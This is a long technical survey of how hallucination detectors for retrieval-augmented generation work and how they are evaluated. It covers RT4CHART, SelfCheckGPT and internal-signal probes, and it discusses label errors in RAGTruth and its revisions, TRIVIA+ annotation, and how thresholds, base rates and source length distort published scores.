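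FaithJudge, from Tamber and colleagues, gives the judge examples instead of training it. The prompt includes other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinated spans, noted the relevant source text and labelled each span as unwanted, benign or questionable. FaithBench has ten summaries of each of its 75 articles, so the prompt could include nine annotated summaries when the judge assessed the tenth. With these examples, OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with at most 68.8% without them.

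FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries labelled unwanted (81%) and 27 of the 203 labelled consistent (13%). The 84.0% figure excludes the benign and questionable summaries, on which its verdicts were unreliable. For example, it flagged 34 of the 84 benign ones. Recall rose as the prompt included more annotated examples, so the method depends on people having already checked several responses to the same source. That is practical for a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same articles, but a live filter has no such examples for a new document.

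Judges don't always follow the definition in their prompt, as Valjakka and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.7 showed. They may also rate their own output too highly, so Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard uses three judges from different companies to limit this bias. Tamber and colleagues saw little sign of it in a small comparison, where Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for fewest hallucinations and the two other judges ranked it first.

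### Agreement among repeated samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples several answers to the same question from the generator and measures how well they agree. It relies on the observation that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned and vary the ones it makes up. The method needs neither a source nor access to the generator's internals, so it works with any commercial model.

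Manakul and colleagues offer five ways to measure agreement. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes the simplest, which counts word sequences. The generator writes one response at temperature zero, which makes it pick the most likely words, and then several more at a high temperature, which varies the words. The method builds a word-frequency model from the varied responses and treats the original response as suspect if it is improbable under that model. A sound response can score lower just because it uses different wording.

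Yu adapted another variant to RAG to compare it with RT4CHART. The generator writes ten more answers from the same source and question, and an LLM then judges whether each one supports the original response. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and an unclear verdict as 0.5, and the filter flags the response if the average is above 0.5. Six "no" verdicts, three "yes" and one unclear would average 0.65, so the filter would flag the response.

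Agreement among sampled answers is weak evidence that they are faithful to the source. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) points out that sampling misses an unsupported claim that the model repeats consistently. For example, if a generator learned in training that software subscriptions usually include email support, it may add this to every sampled answer, and the answers will agree whatever the source contains.

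### Signals from inside a model

Some detectors try to measure whether the generator used the source at all. *ReDeEP* (2024) traces RAG hallucinations to two parts of the network. Copying heads carry information from the source into the response, and knowledge layers add what the model stored during training. The method gives each token t a score:

H(t) = Σ α · P(t, l) − Σ β · E(t, l, h)

P(t, l) is the contribution of stored knowledge in layer l, summed over the knowledge layers. E(t, l, h) is the use of the source by head h in layer l, summed over the copying heads. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a later variant, says the calculation of E starts from the source tokens that receive the most attention. The weights α and β are positive numbers fitted by regression, so more stored knowledge raises a token's hallucination score and more use of the source lowers it. The score for a response is the average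 over its tokens, so one wrong date in a long answer barely changes it.

A response can also draw heavily on the source and still contradict it, for example by saying "verification is not required" when the passage says it is. Correct text can look suspicious, because once a response has taken a name from the source, later words may depend more on the earlier part of the response than on the source. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) reduces these false alarms by also tracking how information from the source passes through earlier tokens.

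The probes in SIRIN are small classifiers that learn which patterns inside a language model go with hallucination, rather than relying on patterns specified in advance. The toolkit runs the source, question and response through a language model once, collects the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes for each token) and passes a condensed version to the probe, which returns a score. If a company's generator is available only through an API, SIRIN can't collect its hidden states, so it runs the finished text through a second, open model.

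A probe on a model other than the generator has no information about how the generator produced the response, so it works more like a text classifier. In Parchiev and colleagues' RAGTruth test, probes on Qwen3-4B examined responses that other models had written. The best probe scored 0.880 AUROC on question answering, below the 0.935 of the same model trained as a judge.

In a test on a different dataset, where Qwen3-4B wrote the answers itself, the best probe scored 0.784 and the trained judge scored 0.870. Measures of the generator's uncertainty, such as how evenly it spread its probability over possible next words, scored at most 0.690, even when combined. These measures need no labelled data, but a generator can assign high probability to an unfaithful answer.

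Bouke's method needs only word probabilities, and any open model can supply them. It computes how probable each sentence of the finished response is with the source in the prompt and again without it:

gap(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, c) − log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎)]

Here y is a sentence of |y| tokens, yₜ is its t-th token, y₍<t₎ is the text before that token and c is the source. A supported sentence should become less probable when the source is removed, so a small gap suggests that the sentence is unsupported. Repeating the calculation with one chunk removed at a time also suggests which passage supports the sentence. On RAGTruth, the gap alone scored between 0.717 and 0.745 AUROC with six models. The smallest model needed about one forty-seventh of the computation of an LLM judge, but the judge was more accurate. The gap worked worst for short factual answers, because a model that learned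 the answer in training gives it a high probability with or without the source.

### RT4CHART, step by step

Yu's RT4CHART uses an LLM judge in several stages and returns the source sentences behind its verdicts. Yu illustrates it with a source of four sentences about a free trial, paraphrased here:

1. The promotional extension is only for the free-trial plan.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation.
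3. The trial lasts 14 days.
4. An eligible user may request one seven-day extension.

A user asks for the rules of the free trial, and the response makes the five claims in the table below.

An LLM splits each sentence of the response into claims that make sense by themselves, keeping negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". It works without the source so that the source can't influence the wording of the claims. If the LLM drops a qualifier, the judge checks the claim without it.

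In its local check, RT4CHART cuts the source into overlapping chunks, and the judge compares every claim with every chunk. In the example, each chunk has two sentences and shares one with the next. The possible verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "not found".

**Combining chunks.** The detector labels a claim "contradicted" if any chunk contradicts it, "supported" if at least one chunk supports it and none contradicts it, and "not found" otherwise.

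**Global check.** The judge then compares each claim with the whole source. If the local check found the claim supported or contradicted, the judge also receives the relevant chunk as a hint, but it must extract the evidence again from the full text. If the local check found neither, the judge searches without a hint.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Combined | After global check |
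| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| 2. Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| 3. The trial lasts 14 days | Not found | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 4. Verified new users can extend the trial once, by 7 days | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | **Supported** |
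| 5. The trial includes priority email support | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Claim 4 depends on three source sentences. Sentence 1 links the extension to the free trial, sentence 2 limits it to verified new users, and sentence 4 specifies a single extension and its length. No chunk supports the whole claim, because the one with sentences 1 and 2 doesn't mention a seven-day extension and the one with sentence 4 doesn't specify who is eligible. The local check therefore fails the claim, and a detector that stopped there would raise a false alarm. With the whole source available, the judge combines the three sentences and passes the claim. Claim 5 gets the same local verdicts but also fails against the whole source, which doesn't mention email support.

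The detector labels a response "contradicted" if any of its claims is contradicted, and "not found" if none is contradicted but at least one is not found. Both labels count as hallucinations, so a response passes only if all its claims pass. Here, claims 1 and 2 are enough to fail the response.

RT4CHART's rule for combining chunks treats conflicting documents differently from MiniCheck's. If the two web pages from the earlier example, with monthly fees of $10 and $12, fall in different chunks, MiniCheck's rule passes either figure because one chunk supports it. RT4CHART's local check marks either figure as contradicted, and the global check then has to resolve the conflict. Yu reports that redundant or conflicting sources lead RT4CHART to flag faithful responses.

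The two-sentence chunks are only for illustration. Yu normally uses chunks of 25 sentences with an overlap of 10, so this whole source would fit in one chunk and claim 4 would probably pass immediately. When Yu shortened the chunks to 15 sentences and kept the overlap at 10, precision fell from 77% to 64%. Shorter chunks split the evidence for more claims and give the judge more chances to wrongly report a contradiction.

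In the example, the global check keeps a sound claim from being flagged. In Yu's tests, however, adding it raised recall and slightly lowered precision on both test sets, so overall it flagged more responses. The example's five claims and three chunks require 15 local verdicts and five global ones. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, checking a response cost about one US cent on average.

### Why long responses raise more false alarms

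Flagging a response when any claim fails makes sense if a single error can do harm, but it also gives the detector more chances to be wrong. By the formula given earlier, the probability of a false alarm on a response with n sound claims is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the probability of wrongly flagging each claim and the mistakes are independent. Even a small e adds up:

| Sound claims in the response | False alarms if e = 1% | False alarms if e = 2% | Largest e that keeps false alarms at 10% |
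| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 33.2% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 55.4% | 0.3% |

Even a short text can contain about forty claims. Tang and colleagues mention a set of biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts each. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of supported facts would flag between 41% and 56% of such biographies even if every fact in them were supported.

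The independence assumption is doubtful, because a judge that misreads one passage may wrongly flag every claim that depends on that passage. Without the assumption, the false-alarm rate can be anywhere from e, if all the mistakes fall in the same responses, to n × e, if no response has more than one. For 20 claims and an error rate of 2%, the range is 2% to 40%, and independence gives 33%. Finding the actual rate requires measuring false alarms on whole responses of the length the application produces.

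False flags also inflate recall when a test scores whole responses. Suppose a response has one hallucinated claim, which the detector catches 60% of the time, and 19 sound claims, each with a 2% chance of a false flag. The detector flags the response with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 73%. Recall would therefore be recorded as 73%, although in some of those cases the detector missed the hallucinated claim and flagged only sound ones.

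Averaging the claim scores, as SummaC-ZS does with sentences, avoids accumulating false alarms but hides errors. If 19 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the average is 0.905, far above a threshold of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows the trade-off. When they divided summaries into segments and flagged a summary if any segment scored low, HHEM's recall rose from 32.2% to 54.4%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 20.6% to 31.0%.

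### Which products disclose their method

Anyone can inspect LettuceDetect, because Kovács and Recski released its code and trained models under the permissive MIT licence and its training data is public. Tang and colleagues released MiniCheck's models and code, along with the code for generating its training data. The leaderboards Galileo's Hallucination Index and FACTS Grounding name the models they use as judges.

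Vectara discloses less about its newer models than about its first. For HHEM-1.0, it named the base model and several training datasets. Anyone can download HHEM-2.1-Open, but Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, write that its training details are confidential. They do disclose that its training data included RAGTruth's training set, which matters when comparing its RAGTruth scores with those of a detector that never trained on that set.

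HHEM-2.3 is available only through Vectara's platform, and in its published comparison Vectara describes it only as "a more advanced model" with a longer context window. Customers may not be using the version in that comparison, because *Evaluate Factual Consistency*, the documentation for Vectara's checking service, lists version 2.2 as the default.

AWS's user guide describes the contextual grounding check's inputs, two scores and thresholds. This is enough to operate the filter, but to learn how it handles a long source, or evidence spread over several passages, a customer has to test it on examples like claim 4.

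## How test sets are labelled, and how label errors distort scores

Recall and precision measure how closely a detector's verdicts match the labels in a test set. If the annotators missed an error, a detector that flags it is marked as raising a false alarm. This has happened on a large scale with RAGTruth, a dataset used to train or test many detectors. Two teams have relabelled test responses from it, and both marked far more errors than the original annotators had.

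### RAGTruth's original labels

Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses by giving each of 2,965 inputs to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. For question answering, the models received an everyday question and three retrieved passages; for summarisation, a news article; and for data-to-text writing, the Yelp record of a restaurant or bar with up to three customer reviews. The hallucinations occurred naturally, since nobody asked the models to make mistakes.

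The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. They saw each source on one page with all six responses to it and marked the hallucinated spans. For each span, they recorded whether it conflicted with the source or merely lacked support, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. Two annotators labelled every response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. The final labels marked 43% of responses as containing a hallucination, with about 30% in question answering and summarisation and 69% in data-to-text writing.

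Agreement of 91.8% is well above chance, since two people who each flagged 43% of the responses at random would agree on 51% of them. But errors that both annotators missed don't lower the agreement rate, which would be 100% if neither of them flagged anything.

Researchers still rely on these labels. In 2026, Furumai and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough to score individual tokens. *LEMON* (2026), which presents a detector based on a model's attention patterns, uses the original spans unchanged for three of its six models.

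### Two revisions

The smaller revision, Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*), covers 408 test responses from question answering and summarisation. According to Yu, two annotators reviewed the responses independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Ordinary carelessness probably doesn't explain a tenfold rise. If the original span agreement of 78.8% means that both annotators marked 78.8% of the spans that either marked, and each overlooked spans independently, then each would have found about 88% of the errors and both would have missed only 1.4%. So the original annotators must have tended to miss the same kinds of error, or must not have regarded most of the added spans as errors.

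The tenfold figure also shouldn't be applied to the rest of RAGTruth, because the original annotators marked only 0.21 spans per response in this subset, about half the average of 0.43 for the same two tasks across the whole dataset.

Yu's own revision, RAGTruth-Enhance, is broader, covering 2,675 of the 2,700 test responses and all three tasks. An LLM checked each response, and its verdict differed from the original labels for 1,546 of them (58%). Two members of Yu's team reviewed each of these independently and discussed any disagreement. The team kept the original labels for the rest. The new labels contain 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans and 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses, which raises the share of responses with hallucinations from 35% to about 59%. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of the responses now labelled as hallucinated.

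Yu sorted the 3,540 added spans by kind. The sources below are paraphrased:

| Kind of error | Spans added | Source | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 (39%) | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is "a common route to Syria" |
| Number or logic | 900 (25%) | 100 people fell ill: 95 passengers and 5 crew | "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
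| Inference stated as fact | 621 (18%) | To sue, a fraternity would have to establish damages | It "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm" |
| Prior knowledge | 286 (8%) | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 (10%) | | |

The miscounted passengers and the changed name contradict the source, so they are errors under any faithfulness standard. "A common route" is more debatable, because a reader could reasonably guess that many people take the easiest way in.

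### What missing labels do to a score

The invented filter flags 170 of 1,000 responses, including 80 of the 100 labelled as hallucinated. Suppose the annotators missed hallucinations in another 60 responses, 30 of which the filter flagged.

| | Incomplete labels | Complete labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated responses | 100 | 160 |
| Rightly flagged | 80 | 110 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 60 |
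| Missed | 20 | 50 |
| Precision | 47% | 65% |
| Recall | 80% | 69% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 7% |

The filter made the same decisions in both columns. Thirty of its apparent false alarms were correct flags, and 30 of the responses it seemed to pass correctly were misses.

Adding missing labels can't lower precision, because it only turns wrong flags into right ones. The new recall is a weighted average of the detector's 80% recall on the hallucinations the annotators had found and its 50% recall on the ones they had missed. Recall therefore falls whenever a detector is worse at finding the missed errors. It will usually be worse, because errors that two careful readers miss tend to be subtle.

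Yu tested RT4CHART and several other detectors on both revisions. These are the scores for whole responses:

| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | Recall | F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| Vectara | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
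| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.143 | 0.244 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.286 |

On RAGTruth++, nearly every response that Vectara's detector and LettuceDetect flagged contained a hallucination, but they missed about three quarters of the hallucinated responses. When LettuceDetect's marked spans are scored by character, 91.2% of the characters it marked were in hallucinated spans, but it found only 13.5% of the hallucinated characters.

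Training probably explains part of this. LettuceDetect learned from RAGTruth's original labels, so it learned to ignore any kind of error the annotators habitually left unmarked. At least one version of Vectara's detector also trained on RAGTruth. RT4CHART, which prompts a general model, had no such training.

The high precision is partly due to the large share of hallucinated responses, which leaves fewer chances for false alarms. About 59% of the responses in RAGTruth-Enhance are hallucinated, so a filter that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.74, higher than either Vectara's detector or LettuceDetect.

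Missing labels can also reverse a ranking. On the original labels, Niu and colleagues found that a Llama-2-13B model trained on RAGTruth beat a prompted GPT-4-turbo, with an F1 of 0.79 against 0.63. GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the labelled hallucinations, but only 46.9% of the responses it flagged were labelled as hallucinated, which means about 1,045 false alarms in 2,700 test responses. RAGTruth-Enhance labels hallucinations in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none. If GPT-4-turbo flagged all of those, its precision on the new labels was 81% and its F1 0.89.

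The trained Llama model raised only about 229 false alarms under the original labels. Even if all of them flagged real hallucinations, the model found at most 61% of the hallucinated responses under the new labels, for an F1 of at most 0.76. These figures are best cases calculated from published totals, and some of GPT-4-turbo's alarms were certainly wrong. But a finding that training on RAGTruth beats prompting a stronger model could simply reflect hallucinations that RAGTruth's labels missed.

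### How far to trust the new labels

In RAGTruth-Enhance, people reviewed a response only if the LLM disagreed with the original labels, so any error that both missed is still unlabelled. Yu's team checked 70 of the unreviewed responses and found that over 98% had correct labels, which means at most one mistake. One mistake in 70 is still compatible with a true error rate of 6% or 7%, which would mean about 75 of the 1,129 unreviewed responses are mislabelled.

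The review itself may have favoured the LLM's judgements. Yu gives 1,546 as both the number of responses the LLM flagged for review and the number whose labels differ from the original. Taken literally, this means the reviewers changed the original labels on every response the LLM flagged. The wording may be loose, but if it is accurate, the human review was a much weaker check than it sounds, and the labels may favour detectors that judge as the LLM does. RT4CHART, which scores best on these labels, is an LLM judge by the same team.

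Blue Guardrails, which publishes RAGTruth++, sells a hallucination detector, so it has a commercial interest in how test sets are labelled. It gains if existing benchmarks look unreliable or if new labels follow the definition its detector applies. Its *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested the detector and six other products on the company's own benchmark of answers about medicines. The company's detector classified 94.4% of the responses correctly, while the others scored between 53.6% and 62.3%. The spans added in RAGTruth++ may still be correct, and anyone can check them against the sources because the dataset is public.

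A stricter standard could also explain part of the increase. Unsupported generalisations and inferences stated as fact make up 56% of the spans added in RAGTruth-Enhance, and people often dispute these kinds of error. However, Niu and colleagues' written definition already covered inferred details and insights, so Yu's reviewers may have applied much the same rule more thoroughly. The added errors of number, logic and prior knowledge come to 1,186 spans, which alone would raise the original total by roughly 70%. The original labels were therefore clearly incomplete, even if the threefold increase partly reflects a stricter reading.

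The two revisions also seem to be labelled to different standards. When Yu replaced RT4CHART's usual judge, GPT-4o mini, with GLM-4.7, F1 rose from 0.776 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell from 0.845 to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance. GLM-4.7 caught at least 98% of the hallucinated responses in both, but a third of its flags were wrong according to RAGTruth-Enhance's labels, compared with a fifth according to RAGTruth++'s. Some of the difference may come from data-to-text writing, which only RAGTruth-Enhance includes. Still, a developer choosing between the two judges by F1 would pick GLM-4.7 if they tested on RAGTruth++ and GPT-4o mini if they tested on RAGTruth-Enhance.

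### TRIVIA+ and its annotators

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University built a new test set, TRIVIA+, for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). It has 3,224 responses by three models to questions from five existing datasets. The source texts average 9,300 characters, about seven times the length of RAGTruth's question-answering sources. Long sources make labelling harder because an annotator has to search the whole text before concluding that it doesn't mention something.

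Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so that annotators would not spend most of their time on sound answers. Because of this selection, the base rate of 35% is not a natural rate.

Annotators gave each sentence of a response one of four labels:

- Supported: the source agrees with the sentence and supports it.
- Contradicted: the source conflicts with it.
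- Not Mentioned: the source neither confirms nor refutes it.
- Supplementary: the sentence doesn't pertain to the question, such as a remark that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article.

Sentences labelled Contradicted or Not Mentioned count as hallucinations. The guidelines also resolve some disputes over true information that is not in the article. Annotators could look up general terms and concepts on the internet, but not particular people, dates or events. If an article mentions only "Docter" and the answer calls him Pete Docter, Pixar's chief creative officer, the sentence is labelled Not Mentioned, although it is true. A sentence that repeats an obvious mistake in the article is labelled Supported.

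Even with these rules and two rounds of training, the 18 annotators found the work difficult. Individually they were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes on a yes-or-no label had been independent, two who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time, so they probably tended to make the same mistakes.

Chen and colleagues therefore collected several votes on each sample. For about a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two did, for a maximum of six. Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate from the pattern of votes, and dropped several weak annotators. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each sample in the rest of the data, and the majority vote set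 the label.

If three annotators are each 77% accurate, their majority vote on a yes-or-no label would be right about 87% of the time, again assuming independent mistakes. Dropping the weakest annotators should have raised that figure. But on samples with three votes, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.46. Even a perfect detector would therefore disagree with some of the final labels.

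A response takes the strictest label of any of its sentences. In one example, the source gives the dates and place of the Battle of Gettysburg, and adds that it had the most casualties of the war and is often called the turning point. The response makes three statements:

| Sentence | Label |
| --- | --- |
| The battle lasted from July 1 to July 3, 1863 | Supported |
| It took place near Gettysburg and caused over 50,000 casualties | Not Mentioned |
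| Many people regard it as the turning point of the Civil War | Supported |

The source doesn't give the number of casualties, so the whole response counts as hallucinated. Under this rule, one sentence wrongly labelled Not Mentioned is enough to make a sound response count as hallucinated. Label errors therefore accumulate across sentences, as false flags do in a detector that checks claims one by one.

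### Grading a judge with a similar judge

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers use an LLM to label responses instead. *LEMON* used Qwen2.5-32B to mark the hallucinated spans in responses by three models that RAGTruth doesn't cover, two of them smaller Qwen2.5 models. Furumai and colleagues used a second dataset, HalluRAG, in which GPT-4o had labelled whole sentences. To get labels for single tokens, they counted every token in a flagged sentence as hallucinated, including the correct ones.

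Chen and colleagues measured how labels from an LLM judge affect a detector's score. They prompted the judge to label TRIVIA+, and its labels matched the human labels on 74.9% of responses. They then scored four other detectors against both sets of labels. Two of these were variants of the judge, one with three examples added to its prompt and one with a prompt rewritten by an automatic tool.

| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, LLM labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, LLM labels |
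| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 72.7% | 68.5% |

The four detectors score almost the same against human labels, but the two judge variants appear excellent and far ahead of the others when scored against the LLM's labels.

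F1 rose for all four, but accuracy rose only for the judge's variants. The other F1 increases are probably due to a higher base rate of hallucination, since F1 tends to rise with the base rate. The judge's precision and recall imply that it labelled about 47% of the test responses as hallucinated, compared with 35% for the annotators.

The accuracy figures also show that the judge and its variant made mostly the same mistakes. The original judge was wrong on 25.1% of responses, and the version with three examples on 26.2%. They agreed on 93% of responses, but would have agreed on only 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Both were therefore wrong on about 22% of all responses, so the variant repeated nearly nine in ten of the original's mistakes. The test counted these shared mistakes as correct verdicts.

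This is why a judge shouldn't be graded by a similar judge. If both accept a plausible inference that the source doesn't support, the score goes up, and adding more test data labelled the same way won't reveal the mistake. The variants in this experiment are very similar to the judge that made the labels, so two models from different companies would probably share fewer mistakes. Measuring how many they share would require human labels for at least a sample of the responses.

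Other kinds of label error lowered scores. Chen and colleagues also corrupted 15% of the human labels in three ways. The judge with three examples scored an F1 of 0.692 on the clean labels. Its score fell to 0.682 when they substituted all the dissenting verdicts of a few randomly chosen annotators, to 0.636 when they substituted dissenting verdicts picked at random from any annotator, and to 0.613 when they flipped labels at random. Random flips lowered the score most, probably because they fall on easy responses that a detector gets right, while annotators tend to disagree about hard ones.

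Label errors also affected scores less in training than in testing. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the LLM's labels and tested it on human ones, its F1 fell only from 0.663 to 0.643. A developer with a small budget for human annotation should therefore probably spend it on the test set first.

### The same detector under different settings

Labels aren't the only reason that published scores conflict. Three teams tested SelfCheckGPT, which looks for disagreement among repeated answers, on RAGTruth responses:

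| Test | Labels | Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Niu and colleagues | Original, question answering | 3 extra answers, GPT-3.5 compares | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Original, question answering | 3 extra answers, entailment classifier compares | 20.9% | 93.8% |
| Yu | RAGTruth-Enhance, all tasks | 10 extra answers, an LLM compares | 100% | 16.7% |

The method's recall ranges from almost zero to nearly 100%, depending on the test. Different labels may explain some of Yu's result, but the other two teams used the same labels for the same task and their recall figures still differed by 36 points.

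Much of the variation comes from the threshold. Yu used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Chen and colleagues picked the one that gave the highest F1 on the test data, which they acknowledge may make the scores optimistic. When a detector can barely separate sound responses from hallucinated ones, the threshold with the highest F1 is often one that flags nearly everything. A company running a filter has to set its threshold before it sees the responses, and should expect a somewhat lower F1 than a threshold chosen afterwards would give.

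## Which hallucinations detectors miss

A detector's recall depends on the labels, the threshold and the errors in the test set. The same detector can catch nearly all the errors in one dataset and fewer than half in another, so developers can learn little from its recall unless the test errors resemble those their own system makes.

### Natural and synthetic errors

Synthetic hallucinations are easy to collect because whoever requests the error knows the label. HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, contains answers that ChatGPT wrote when told to be plausible but wrong. Chen and colleagues, who built TRIVIA+, tested detectors on HaluEval's questions and on two sets of natural errors, RAGTruth's questions and TRIVIA+ itself. The detectors included Mistral-7B, a small older model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples, and an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, with no training for the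 task. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Test set | Mistral F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Judge F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval (synthetic) | 0.996 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.825 | 87% | 24% |
| RAGTruth questions | 0.671 | 70% | 9% | 0.617 | 86% | 20% |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.663 | 77% | 30% | 0.694 | 82% | 29% |

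The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on HaluEval's synthetic errors, with an F1 of 0.996, but missed 30% of the natural errors in RAGTruth. Its F1 was lower on RAGTruth partly because only about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test are hallucinated, compared with half of HaluEval's. If half of the RAGTruth answers were hallucinated, the same recall and false-positive rate would still give an F1 of only about 0.78.

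The judge's F1 also fell sharply between HaluEval and RAGTruth, but its recall and false-positive rate hardly changed, so almost all of the drop comes from the difference in how common hallucinations are in the two datasets. Testing on synthetic errors therefore seems to inflate the scores of detectors trained on them much more than the scores of judges.

The reason is that a trained detector can learn what a requested error looks like. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by their embeddings, HaluEval's hallucinated answers formed a separate group, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with sound answers. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) found an even simpler clue when they scored HaluEval's answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences that an answer shares with its source. Higher overlap indicated a hallucinated answer, with an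 AUROC of 0.817, although it would normally suggest a faithful one. This is probably because the correct answers are often just a name or a short phrase, while ChatGPT's wrong answers are full sentences that reuse the source's words. A live filter that treated high overlap as a sign of hallucination would block the responses whose wording is closest to the source.

### Long sources

Every detector that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ did worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, or roughly two pages:

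| Detector | F1, under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Same judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Same judge with rewritten prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using a small GPT-4 model | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |

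F1 falls by 0.09 to 0.23 between the first and last columns. Some of this could again be due to the base rate, which the breakdown doesn't give for each length. If 25% of the responses to long sources were hallucinated, instead of 35% as in the whole dataset, the plain judge's F1 would drop from 0.69 to 0.61 with no change in its ability. But the base rate would have to be about 19% to explain the fine-tuned detector's 0.504, so length probably makes detection harder. Length also makes labelling harder, so some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may be errors by the annotators.

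ReDeEP, which tracks a model's use of the source, could not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ responses because the sources were too long. A live filter would have to block such responses or pass them unchecked.

Detectors that cut off long sources still return a score, so their failures are harder to notice. Faujdar and Kadvani first ran a small entailment classifier on only the first 800 characters of each source. On HaluEval's summaries, whose sources have a median length of 3,458 characters, the AUROC was 0.567, close to guessing. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised it to 0.629, but doubling it again lowered it to 0.577 because the input exceeded the length the classifier was built for. Splitting the whole source into chunks and averaging the sentence scores gave the best result, 0.683, but took about twenty times as many classifier calls.

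Neither experiment tested a current model as a detector. The judge's performance dropped the least on long sources, and a newer judge's may drop even less.

### Contradictions and scattered evidence

A summary can contradict its source while using the source's own words. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an article says that José Aldo will make the eighth defence of his featherweight title against the Irish fighter Conor McGregor. The summary calls it McGregor's eighth defence. Both names and the number are in the article, so a detector has to work out who is defending the title.

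Yu tested whether detectors label the contradictory responses in RAGTruth-Enhance as contradictory. RT4CHART correctly labelled 40.9% of them, and 62.9% of all the responses it labelled contradictory did contain a contradiction. GPT-4o mini, the older model that RT4CHART uses as its judge, correctly labelled only 27.5% of the contradictory responses when given the whole task in a single prompt.

A filter built on RT4CHART would probably still catch many of the other 59.1% of contradictions, but under the wrong label. RT4CHART also flags claims that it can't find in the source, and it flagged 92% of all hallucinated responses in the dataset. The mislabelling matters if a company blocks contradictions but only marks unsupported claims for review. When RT4CHART did recognise a contradiction, only about half of the source text it cited as evidence was part of the passage that refuted the claim.

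Detectors can find some errors only by combining several parts of the source. Suppose one passage says that customers can cancel free of charge and another limits this to annual plans. A response saying that all customers can cancel free of charge looks supported if the detector checks only the first passage. RT4CHART's global check can catch such cases, and adding it raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% on RAGTruth++ and from 88.1% to 92.0% on RAGTruth-Enhance.

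RT4CHART missed very few hallucinated responses overall with the newer GLM-4.7 as its judge, but Yu doesn't report how many contradictions that version labelled correctly.

### Contested cases

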